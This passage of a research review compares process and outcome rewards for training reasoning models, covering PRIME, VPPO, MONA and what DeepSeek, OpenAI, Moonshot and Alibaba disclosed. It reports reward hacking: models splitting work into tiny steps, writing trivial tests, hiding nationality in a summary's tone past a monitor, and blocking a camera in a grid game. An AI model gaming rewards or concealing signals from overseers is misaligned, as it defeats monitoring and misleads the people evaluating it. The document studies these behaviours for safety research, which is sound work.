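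The step rewards follow from how language models assign probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. R(y) therefore splits exactly into one term per token:

r(yₜ) = β × log [ P_PRM(yₜ | earlier tokens) / P_ref(yₜ | earlier tokens) ]

A step's reward is the sum of the terms for its tokens. Suppose the first step of a solution is 20 times as likely under the implicit PRM as under the reference, the second step 5 times as likely, and the third one fiftieth as likely. With β at 0.05, the rewards for the three steps are about +0.150, +0.080 and −0.196. They add up to about 0.035. The formula gives the same reward for the whole solution, since 20 × 5 ÷ 50 = 2 and 0.05 × log 2 is about 0.035.

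The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that the third step is wrong, because the implicit PRM is trained only on the total. Whether the low score falls on the right step depends on what the PRM has learned from many solutions, some of which share good or bad steps. No person or machine has judged any step, so PRIME rewards individual steps as process supervision does, but its information comes from outcome supervision.

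The idea of training a process reward model (PRM) without step labels first appeared in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trained such models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths instructions and used them to choose answers. Adding step-level data brought no further improvement, although the earlier work at DeepMind and OpenAI had relied entirely on step labels.

In PRIME, the main model writes four solutions to each problem, and a program grades the final answers (or runs tests, for code). The grades are used to update the implicit PRM, and the main model's reward combines the PRM's token rewards with the grade itself. Updating the PRM throughout training was essential. A PRM that the researchers trained in advance and then froze was at first very accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it got steadily worse as the main model changed, while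 PRMs that kept learning got better. Surprisingly, starting the PRM as a plain copy of the main model also worked better than first training it on 500,000 extra solutions, perhaps because the solutions the copy rated as likely were similar to those the main model actually wrote.

Cui and colleagues briefly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked examples, then compared PRIME with training on final answers alone. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 percent on seven maths and coding benchmarks, and the outcome-only version averaged 36.9. In separate runs, PRIME led by 3.7 points after 800 steps, and by about 4.4 points when the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Each step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 with outcome-only training, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 percent as many steps and about half the time.

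The abstract reports a much larger gain of 15.1 points, from 28.8 percent before reinforcement learning to 43.9 percent after 592 steps of PRIME. Training on final answers alone gained 8.1 points in its first 240 steps. The paper also reports a 6.9 percent improvement over outcome rewards, but that figure is for the reward during training, not test accuracy.

Even the four-point lead may partly reflect a weak baseline. PRIME's final model averaged 48.9 percent on the five maths benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues also used, while the outcome-only model in the same paper averaged 42.4 percent. Cheng and colleagues reached 48.3 percent from the same starting model by rewarding final answers alone. The two groups used different data and training schedules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a well-tuned outcome reward can close much of the gap.

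PRIME also needs a clear verdict of right or wrong at the end of each attempt. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) names this as a limitation and adapts the method for agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Like PRIME, it derives step rewards from judgements of whole attempts, using the ratio of two models' probabilities. These judgements come from comparing two attempts at the same task.

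### Results from 2026

Newer methods mostly give the PRM a smaller role. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use one only to find the first error in failed solutions. They argue that the first wrong step is a matter of fact and that benchmarks such as ProcessBench already test whether PRMs can find it, whereas nobody can say whether a step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.8.

They first measured how much correct work outcome rewards waste. Among 3,000 failed solutions, 88 percent began with at least one correct step, and on average the correct part made up 34 percent of the steps. They also had the model continue failed solutions to 2025 AIME problems from just before the first error. For 8 of the 30 problems, the model had failed in all 32 of its original attempts but reached the right answer from at least one of these partial solutions. This evidence is weaker than it seems,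 because continuing each failed attempt 32 times gives the model about a thousand tries at a problem instead of 32.

The method, VPPO, gives a solution with the right answer a reward of 1. In a failed solution, each token before the first error gets 0.5 and the rest get 0. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem and all of them fail. With ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from them. With VPPO, suppose the rewarded part covers 40 percent of the first solution, 20 percent of the second and none of the others. The average rewards per token are then 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the group average is 0.075. Tokens in the rewarded parts get a weight of +0.425, and all the others get −0.075.

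The group used the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Alibaba's Zhang and colleagues and counted the first step that scored below 0.8 as the first error. This made each training step take about a tenth longer. The table shows average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. "Averaged scores" is an earlier method that mixes the mean step score into the reward for the whole solution, and "share correct" is one that gives a failed solution more reward the later its first error comes.

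| Starting model | GRPO, answers only | Averaged scores | Share correct | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO beat plain GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, while older methods of using step information did worse than plain GRPO in five of six cases. The gain for the 8-billion-parameter model is the least certain, because more than two thirds of it came from one competition. When the VPPO models had 128 attempts at each AIME problem, they beat GRPO by 2.5 to 6.6 points. *DeepSeekMath* had found that reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model could solve at all, so this improvement suggests that giving credit for good openings helps preserve different approaches.

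The model learned to hack the reward here too. The first version rewarded everything before the error, so the model broke its work into many tiny steps, which moved more of its text into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the text just before the error, over a length equal to that of the problem statement. They chose that length because it worked, and they acknowledge that it may not work elsewhere.

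VPPO also never looks for errors in solutions with correct answers, so a solution that reaches the answer by luck or from memory gets the full reward for every token, as it would under GRPO. This makes sense if the goal is higher scores, because answer checks are more reliable than PRMs. But it leaves out the cases that Uesato and colleagues measured as trace error and that gave process supervision its safety rationale. *VeriGate* similarly restricts the PRM, using step scores only when the final answers give the model nothing to learn from.

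*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tries instead to make the scores better suited to models that correct themselves. Many PRMs treat everything after a first error as wrong. This one estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks sound reasoning, and that it repairs reasoning that had already gone wrong. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the new value is

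p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

Suppose the score p is 0.9 and the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. The score falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the model then corrects its mistake in a step with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, the score recovers to about 0.91. Because the final score depends on every step before it, the PRM can learn from final answers as well as from step labels. The researchers trained it on a fifth of OpenAI's human-labelled data, with three solutions labelled only by outcome for every solution with step labels.

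As a training reward, this PRM gave an average improvement of 2.1 percent over Alibaba's PRM. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports beating another process-supervised method by 43.6 to 39.1 on one of Alibaba's maths models and by 52.3 to 49.6 on another. Both results are evidence that step rewards are improving. But both compare one step-based method with another, so they do not show how much either method adds to checking the answers. Liu and colleagues' results show that the contribution can be negative.

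None of these experiments shows a gain at frontier scale. The comparisons with verifiable rewards all used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, usually trained on a few thousand maths problems, and Gao and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to go further. A gain of one to five points on a small model may disappear in a larger one that already checks its own steps, or it may grow on long tasks where a single score at the end gives little information. In early 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the industry's leading models relied mainly on verifiable outcome rewards, and DeepSeek had already listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts for R1. The largest model in the training comparisons described so far is DeepMind's, with 70 billion parameters, and PRM scores worked no better for it than an ORM's.

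## What theory predicts about step feedback

In theory, step feedback could make learning easier, give a model safer incentives, or both. These benefits are independent, since a reward that speeds up learning can also help a model learn bad behaviour faster, and removing a bad incentive may leave the model with less to learn from.

### Assigning credit over a long chain

A learner that sees only outcomes has to compare many solutions to work out which steps mattered (the credit-assignment problem). If a solution has 20 steps with two choices at each, there are more than a million possible solutions but only 40 choices to evaluate, so learning from feedback on each step ought to require far less data.

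Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this intuition fails under certain conditions. Their learner has a fixed collection of past attempts at a task, which records the total reward for each attempt but not the reward for each step. It uses half of the attempts to find a formula for step rewards that add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It then uses the formula to fill in the step rewards for the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that needs them.

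The danger is that errors in the step scores cancel out. The formula might overrate an early step by 0.3 and underrate a later one by 0.3, which gives the right total but misjudges an attempt that takes the first step without the second. The proof relies on attempts that enter and leave the same intermediate state by different routes. If the errors don't cancel on some of these routes, the totals are wrong and fitting corrects the errors. If they cancel on every route, they do no harm to a new policy (a way of choosing steps) that passes through the same state.

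For a task with H steps and n recorded attempts, the error in judging a new policy is at most roughly

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate formulas and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the old attempts cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any one step, in any one state, more likely. Suppose coin flips made the 20 choices in the old attempts, the new policy always makes the same choices, and earlier choices don't affect the later states. Each of the new policy's choices is then twice as likely as before, so C is 2, although its complete solution is about a million times as likely. Simpler analyses depend on the larger number.

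Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with H. If process supervision does better in practice, they suspect the algorithms are the reason, rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. The polynomial factors can still be large, since doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts to keep the same error bound.

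The result is weaker for language models. When a model writes a chain of thought, its state is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering every step then amounts to covering every whole solution. In the coin-flip example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. The guarantee for learning from step labels also gets worse, so the theorem gives little guidance on whether step labels are better.

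They also assume that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards, but human step labels don't add up to the grade from an answer key. The earlier solution that found x = −5 and then dropped the sign had only three correct steps out of four, yet it earned the full reward because its final answer was right. More outcome data would not expose the bad step, since the outcome contains no penalty for it. The theorem is about whether step labels help a model get higher rewards, so it doesn't make them redundant for finding unsound reasoning behind right answers.

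This theorem assumes fixed data, while reinforcement learning usually generates new attempts during training. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. When some fixed set of data could cover every policy under consideration, outcome rewards were again almost as good as step rewards. But fitting step rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because wrong estimates can keep the learner away from the attempts that would correct them. Their algorithm therefore has to estimate the rewards and plan its exploration together.

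They also constructed two-step problems in which learners need far fewer attempts with step rewards than with outcome rewards. If d numbers describe the unknown reward, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² with step rewards, but exponentially with outcome rewards. Doubling d multiplies the first number by four and roughly squares the second. The outcome version is as hard as a known search problem in which most attempts earn the same reward and so give the learner almost no information. These problems are artificial, and nobody has shown that mathematical reasoning resembles them, but they rule out any general claim that outcome rewards are always enough.

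Outcome training can also teach a model about steps indirectly. Fan and colleagues analysed a model that writes out its thoughts before judging whether a solution succeeded. If the model usually judges correctly, and the outcome is hard to guess without thinking, its thoughts must contain information about the outcome. If the outcome also depends closely on which steps are correct, they must also contain information about the steps. This may be why DeepMind's ORM learned to check steps. The argument weakens when a model can guess the outcome from the problem alone, as it might with a memorised answer, or when wrong steps often lead to right answers.

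### Correctness, value and progress

Rollout labels train a PRM to predict success instead of judging correctness, and Gadetsky and colleagues note in a footnote that researchers use the term "process reward model" for both. Formally, a PRM that predicts success is a value function:

value of the steps so far = P(right final answer | problem, steps so far, model that continues)

Using a stronger model to complete the solutions can therefore raise the value of every partial solution without making any of its steps more correct.

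An ORM can also estimate value. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a theorem that an optimally trained ORM's score for a partial solution estimates that solution's chance of success. The method labels steps by finding the first large relative drop in this score. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, is a 50 percent drop and suggests that the latest step was a mistake.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a training reward should measure neither correctness nor value. They reject correctness because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. They want step rewards only as a means to more correct final answers, which departs from OpenAI's stated aim of rewarding reasoning that people endorse.

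Their objection to value is that it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of what came before. Suppose one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 0.55 to 0.50, while a step in another solution raises its chance from 0.20 to 0.40. Ranking by value favours the first step, although it did harm. Setlur and colleagues instead reward progress, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage:

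progress of a step = value after the step − value before it

Suppose a successful solution starts with a 0.3 chance of success, and its four steps bring this to 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The progress rewards are 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, the final value minus the starting value. A filler step, like the second, earns nothing. If the reward were the value itself, the second step would earn 0.5, and each filler step added after the third would earn another 0.9.

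Jia and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast. On average, the sum of the progress rewards differs from the original reward only by a constant, so both have the same best policy, whichever model supplies the values. They also constructed a task in which the policy that maximizes the value reward falls short of the true best by at least a third of the maximum reward. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure in training, where models rewarded with values from a strong model learned only to rephrase the question.

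If the values used to measure progress come from the model being trained, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards changes only the size of the updates, because standard algorithms already estimate each step's advantage. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, called a prover. Measurements from a very weak or very strong prover don't distinguish good steps from bad ones, because the prover fails or succeeds regardless of the step it continues from.

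One way to build a prover is to give the original model K attempts and count a success if any of them works. If the model's chance of success on one attempt is p, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a good step leaves the model with a 0.3 chance and a bad one leaves it with 0.1, the prover's chances after the two steps differ by 0.20 with one attempt, about 0.42 with four and only 0.03 with 32. According to the group's main theorem, a prover helps more when it distinguishes sharply between the model's possible next steps, as long as it doesn't rank them too differently from the model itself.

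The experiments fit the theory fairly well. Four attempts worked better than two or 32 when the researchers used progress scores to guide a search through partial solutions. With reinforcement learning, Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters scored about 7 percentage points higher than they did with outcome rewards, and they matched the outcome-reward results with about a sixth as much training. The smaller model was the better prover for both. These gains are larger than those in most of the later training experiments, but they come from one family of small models.

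The prover's labels still come entirely from final answers, so the gain supports Jia and colleagues' suspicion that step feedback can help by making better use of outcomes, without anyone or anything judging whether a step is sound.

### The tampering argument

The safety case for step feedback follows the same reasoning as Karnofsky's email example. Uesato and colleagues apply it to an assistant that talks to the same users many times. The assistant could raise their total satisfaction by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action on its own merits, the action that changed their preferences gets no credit for the higher ratings that follow.

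The usual alternative is to watch for tampering and penalize it. That works only for tampering that people can detect, and a gradual shift in what users want would be hard to see or measure. Judging actions by foresight can work even if the judge doesn't recognize the manipulation, as long as the manipulation never earns extra reward.

For this to work, the judgement of an action must not depend on what the action later causes, and training must not pass later rewards back to earlier actions. DeepMind's 2022 experiment with PRM scores met the second condition because the researchers treated each step as a separate episode. Many later experiments did not, such as the one in *DeepSeekMath*, where the weight on each step included the scores of all the steps after it.

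Even then, an action could immediately corrupt its own rating, for instance by deceiving the person about to give it. Uesato and colleagues point to *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) for a purer version, in which the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on a separately chosen one. Corrupting the feedback then gives no particular advantage to the action that corrupted it.

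### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the argument into a training rule at Google DeepMind. MONA drops the future rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning counts and uses an overseer's approval instead:

ordinary: immediate reward + expected future rewards

MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues used a causal diagram to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it does have an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. MONA therefore targets reward hacking that takes at least two steps and leaves single-step hacks to other methods.

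In the first MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how thoroughly they covered the problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.8, and the code passes 60 percent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the test score to the pass rate, giving 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA leaves the later pass rate out of the reward for writing tests, so both kinds earn 0.8 and it favours neither.

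The real runs went as this arithmetic predicts. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and in some sets every test had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, hidden tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The setting was contrived, because the researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. But both versions received the same step rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reached earlier steps, so step rewards alone did not prevent the hack.

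In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

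The monitor had little effect on these results. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model trained in the ordinary way still hid nationality. They suspect that the model tended not to mention it from the start.

In the third, a small grid game, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking a camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that an ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. Farquhar and colleagues also let the agent plan further ahead, which made cheating more likely. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well.

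### What MONA gives up

Whether MONA has an alignment tax depends on the measure. It earned less measured reward in the programming and loan experiments, but some of the reward it gave up came from cheating, and it did better on the hidden tests. When the measured reward is exactly what people want, earning less of it would be a real loss. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

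They proved that the loss disappears if the overseer's forecasts are ideal, and that with a forecast based on an expert's own prospects, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Good forecasts are difficult to get. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid game with a learned model of it, and the best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about the safety of learned approval, because these agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that rarely achieves anything has little chance to cheat.

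Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. They expect monitoring to be adequate until AI systems find strategies that people can't recognize as harmful.

### Whether rollout labels keep the protection

The tampering argument holds only if a step isn't rewarded for where it leads, but a rollout label rewards it for that. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out this kind of approval and cite *Math-Shepherd* as an example. They also tested a version of it on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model completed each application, and they used the quality of its decision as the approval for the rewritten text. The model again learned to send hidden signals, putting nationality into the tone of the summary because the frozen copy responded to it, even though no later reward reached the first step.

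The theory of progress rewards leads to the same conclusion. If rewarding a step for the model's own progress gives the same updates as rewarding the outcome, it must also give the same incentives, including any incentive to tamper. Using a different prover changes the incentive without removing it. Rollout labels are useful for learning because they are linked to eventual success, but that link also removes the safety benefit. For example, if a customer-service agent flatters a customer and continuations from that point tend to end in higher ratings, a rollout label would count the flattery as progress and reward it before the customer had rated anything.

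This loss hardly matters in mathematics, because a model's solution can't change the answer key. Rollout labels can still reward unsound steps there, but they don't give the model a judge to manipulate. The loss would matter for agents whose actions affect the people or systems that evaluate them. A PRM trained once on old rollouts might still give some protection, since its training data wouldn't include examples of a new kind of manipulation succeeding, but repeatedly retraining it on the latest attempts would gradually remove that protection. PRIME has the same weakness, because its step rewards come from a model that learns from final answers throughout training.

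Human step labels avoid this problem if people judge the step itself, and a language model's judgements can too. But the argument also requires the developer to stop later rewards from reaching earlier steps, so that a right answer earns credit only for the final step. In the experiments with small models, most of the improvement came from rewarding the whole solution when the final answer was right.

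## What developers disclosed about training their reasoning models

In early 2025 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba each described training a large reasoning model by rewarding right answers, without separate rewards for good steps. OpenAI, whose researchers had made the best-known case for process supervision, has not said what it rewarded when it trained o1. Later in 2025 some developers began to grade written reasoning because they wanted models to write proofs, which have no final answer to check. DeepSeek scored each proof as a whole rather than step by step.

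### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, about fifteen months after its study of process supervision. According to the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The model improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It also learned to notice mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when it got stuck. OpenAI did not describe the reward it used to teach these behaviors.

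OpenAI did mention a "learned scoring function" that helped choose answers. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems with one attempt at each, and 12.5 when it gave the most common of 64 answers. When the scoring function ranked 1,000 solutions to each problem, the average rose to 13.9. For a programming olympiad, the company used a scoring function together with test cases to decide which 50 programs to submit for each problem. These submissions scored 213 points, compared with 156 for programs chosen at random.

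In both cases the function served the same purpose as the PRM in Lightman and colleagues' study. But it may have been an ORM or some other kind of model, and OpenAI did not say whether it also provided a reward during training.

OpenAI withheld o1's chains of thought and showed users a summary instead. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden text. OpenAI wrote that for monitoring to work, it could not train "policy compliance or user preferences" into the chain of thought. This does not show whether OpenAI scored individual maths steps for correctness, since such scores fall into neither category. In 2023 the company had promoted process supervision as a way to get reasoning that people endorse, but most o1 users could not read the model's chains of thought.

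Three researchers who worked on o1 said a little more in an interview with Sequoia Capital. Hunter Lightman recalled that a model trained with the new method scored higher on maths tests than any of the team's earlier attempts, including its "bespoke systems". He did not say whether the 2023 PRM was one of those systems. Noam Brown said the team had long discussed how to make a model backtrack, then tried letting it think for longer, and backtracking emerged almost by itself. Both recollections suggest that the method was simpler than earlier ones. But the interviewer had acknowledged that the researchers were limited in what they could say, and letting a model think for longer is compatible with any kind of reward.

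Outsiders have made conflicting guesses about whether OpenAI used PRMs to train o1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a belief that OpenAI used them alongside outcome rewards, based on the company's published PRM research and its description of o1's reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that OpenAI has not disclosed the recipe. The guide also defines a step's reward as the probability of reaching the right answer, so the PRM it describes would predict success rather than judge whether a step is sound. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) instead presents o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of training with rule-based answer checks, and Lambert's textbook takes the same view. None of these works cites a statement from OpenAI about the reward, so they are weak evidence either way.

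### The people who worked on both projects

Lightman and colleagues' paper has ten authors, five of whom appear in OpenAI's list of contributors to o1. Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever are among the 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research. Bowen Baker is in a lower tier of contributors and also helped to test the model by attacking it. The other five, including Jan Leike and John Schulman, are not on the list.

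Jonathan Uesato, first author of the DeepMind study, is also listed, but under "preparedness evaluations" (OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities) rather than research on reasoning. Francis Song, listed as a foundational contributor, has the same name as one of Uesato's DeepMind coauthors. They are probably the same person, but the list gives no affiliations or work histories that would confirm it.

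This overlap makes it nearly certain that the people who trained o1 understood process supervision and knew its results, but it doesn't show that they used it. Researchers carry skills, test problems and a sense of what failed from one project to the next, and they often drop a method because they know it well. The list also omits what each person did.

DeepSeek's papers show why a model's training method can't be reliably inferred from its contributors' names. Zhihong Shao was first author of *DeepSeekMath*, which in 2024 reported better results from step rewards than from a learned outcome reward. Shao also coauthored the R1 paper, which rejected PRMs. People now argue from o1's contributors that it was trained with step rewards. If DeepSeek had published only a list of R1's contributors, the same argument could have led an outsider to the wrong conclusion about R1.

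### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek described its training in far more detail in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first showing it worked examples. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. A separate reward encouraged the model to write out and label its reasoning before giving the answer.

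As training went on, R1-Zero wrote words such as "wait" more often, which DeepSeek's researchers took as a sign of reflection. They had not rewarded it for reconsidering a step, so the similar behavior OpenAI described in o1 is not evidence that OpenAI used step rewards.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language when it trained R1. This was feedback on the chain of thought, but only on its language, not on whether the reasoning was sound. R1's training also included rounds of imitation, which the researchers considered crucial for tasks such as creative writing, where they had no reliable reward.

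DeepSeek's researchers were wary of using human examples to teach reasoning. They argued that people's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and that a model trained to imitate them might never discover better strategies. They saw an advantage in letting the model find its own way of reasoning, whereas OpenAI's researchers had hoped in 2023 to reward reasoning that people approve of.

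DeepSeek tried a process reward model (PRM) early in R1's development and gave three reasons for dropping it. One was that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Earlier groups had avoided this problem in maths by treating each line, or each run of tokens of a certain length, as a step. This worked well enough for choosing answers, so the objection is stronger for general reasoning than for maths. It is also stronger in training, where a model can change how it divides its work to get more reward.

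Another reason was that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and that human labels don't scale. Most of the published evidence supports them. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba showed that PRMs trained on rollout labels locate errors poorly, and *GRAIL* (2026) still describes PRMs as difficult to scale because they need either extensive human annotation or trained verifiers. But Zhang and colleagues also built much better PRMs by having a large language model check each step, so automatic labels can be good if the model checking the steps is capable enough.

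The third reason was reward hacking, which the paper calls inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward. Retraining the PRM to counter it would take more compute and complicate training. Small laboratory experiments have repeatedly produced this kind of hacking, but some that gave the PRM a limited role got modest gains without a collapse, so "inevitable" is too strong as a claim about every use of a PRM.

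DeepSeek's researchers concluded that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that in their large-scale training the advantages were small compared with the extra computing. They presented their failed attempt as a lesson and said it does not mean such methods can't produce effective reasoning models.

That caveat deserves some weight, because DeepSeek's account of the failure gives no figures and leaves out how the researchers labelled the steps, how they combined the PRM's scores with the answer check, and which model they trained. Early in the project, DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but these did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and became repetitive as their answers got longer. Training worked only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. If the PRM attempt used one of the smaller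 models, its failure may be weak evidence about what a PRM could do for a larger one.

The researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, in which a model breaks its answer into parts and explores several continuations of each. A value model guided the search by scoring partial solutions. This was the second failed attempt to use such scores, as the researchers could not make the search improve the main model round after round. Text allows far more continuations than chess, and when they limited how far the search could branch, the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train to score partial solutions accurately.

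Reliable checks of the result did work. DeepSeek's researchers found that rewards from fixed rules resisted hacking, as did rewards from a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The language model worked best when the correct answer was a phrase or a single sentence. Neither was much use for long or open-ended writing, where people disagree about what is correct.

### Kimi, Qwen and the use of wrong steps

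Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, made the same decision at about the same time. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) described their method as simple and said it worked without PRMs, value functions or tree search. The model scored 77.5 percent on the AIME, slightly above the 74.4 percent that OpenAI had reported for o1 with a single attempt. They used a learned reward model only to check final answers, and they left proof questions out of the training data.

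The group also argued against penalizing wrong steps. Suppose a model tries to factor an equation, finds that this doesn't work, says so, and then solves the problem by substitution. A step scorer would mark down the failed factoring, so training would make the model less likely to try it. But the model needs practice at noticing a bad start and recovering from it. If only the final answer earns a reward, training reinforces the whole sequence, including the mistake and the recovery.

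DeepSeek's researchers made a related point about value models. A long chain of thought often revises or contradicts its earlier steps, so its beginning poorly predicts whether the model will succeed.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News that R1-Zero's training rewarded every token in a successful attempt, including tangents and dead ends. He thought it strange to train a system only on outcomes and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". He also doubted that the text the model generates corresponds to a step-by-step solution or gives users any insight into how the model works.

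Both sides are right about what outcome training rewards. Rewarding a solution that includes a dead end can teach a model to recover from one, but a solution with a pointless detour earns the same reward. Kambhampati's conclusion goes further than the evidence, though, if it means that outcome training teaches a model nothing about good reasoning. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, R1 identified the first wrong step in other models' solutions better than dedicated PRMs did. Because that comparison tested how well R1 judges steps, it can't show whether R1's own chain of thought faithfully records how it reached an answer.

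The argument from recovery also applies mainly to PRMs that treat everything after the first error as wrong, as many do. A scorer that gives credit for repairing a mistake would avoid much of the problem, and researchers began building such scorers in 2026. Du and colleagues argued against step penalties in general terms, but their model's success does not show how it would have performed with a better scorer.

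Alibaba's record is more surprising because its researchers had built some of the best public PRMs. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a learned reward model that the company used for reinforcement learning and to choose among answers. By March 2025 the company had changed its approach. Its Qwen team wrote that the first stage of reinforcement learning for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, used outcome-based rewards "rather than relying on traditional reward models". A program checked the final answers to maths problems, and a server ran the model's code against tests. *Compact Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the model got no partial credit for intermediate steps.

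*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how little labelled data this approach can need. For the reinforcement learning stage on reasoning, the developers collected 3,995 problems with checkable answers, choosing ones that were difficult for the model but still learnable. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1. OpenAI had collected about 800,000 step labels in 2023. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Qwen3 had already learned from many worked examples before this stage and the step labels trained a different kind of model. Still, a developer who could get a 15-point gain from about 4,000 checkable problems had little reason to hire people to read solutions line by line.

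### DeepSeek's proof verifier

Developers can check a model's final answer only when the problem has one, and by November 2025 DeepSeek had run into this limit in mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wrote that models trained on final answers could do very well in competitions with numerical answers but still often wrote invalid proofs. The models also approved proofs with obvious flaws. The group argued that training for correct answers did not guarantee correct reasoning, and that proving a theorem consists entirely of reasoning.

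To solve this, the group trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, describes any problems and scores it. The verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error. The group collected 17,503 problems from maths contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these proofs.

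The verifier learned from those scores by reinforcement learning. Apart from a check on its format, its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If an expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier earned a reward of 0.5. But the verifier could earn the full reward on a bad proof by giving it a low score and inventing a mistake, a flaw similar to the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning.

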